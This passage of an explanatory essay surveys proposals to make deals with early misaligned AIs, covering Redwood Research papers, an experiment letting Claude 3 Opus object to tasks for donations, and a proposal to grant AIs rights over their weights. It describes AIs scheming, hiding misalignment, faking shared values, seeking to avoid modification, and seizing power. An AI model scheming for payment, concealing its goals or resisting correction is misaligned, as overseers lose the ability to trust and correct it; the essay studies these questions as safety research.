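The same doubt makes it harder to offer an AI a better alternative. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, suggests paying early misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. It defines "early" AIs as those with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI may have few good options, because later AIs with different goals could replace it before it became powerful enough to act. An AI that could already take over would probably refuse the deal.

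A deal also has a last move. If the AI reveals its secrets first, people can refuse to pay, and if they pay first, it can keep the secrets. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Evidence of misalignment can often be checked at once, but a promise not to seize power cannot. According to the taxonomy, if AI progresses very quickly, there may also be little time between when people can control an AI without a deal and when no deal they can offer is good enough.

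AIs have reason to distrust human promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over AIs that the AIs are poorly placed to judge what is true. Researchers also routinely deceive models in tests, so an offer of payment could be another test. Even an honest company may be unable to keep its promises. A reader commenting on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objects that no company can guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, and that making such a promise could damage human credibility.

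There is little evidence on whether payment works. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In one version, objecting came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the offer more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to raise its objection with Fish did. Claude 3 Opus was probably not much of an optimizer, so a system that valued money only as a means to its goals might respond differently.

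Payment can also create bad incentives. An AI that expects $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed could scheme to sell the evidence. Salib told Transformer that an AI that reveals its misalignment gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. The payment would have to be worth more to the AI than everything it could otherwise have achieved. It is also unclear whether a deal with one copy of the AI would bind the others.

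*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs permanent rights instead of individual payments. An AI would own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist. The paper argues that peace would then be in the AI's interest even if it had only pretended to share human values. But those rights give an optimizer a reason to keep the peace only while it expects to gain more from them than from taking control, so a sufficiently powerful AI could still attack.
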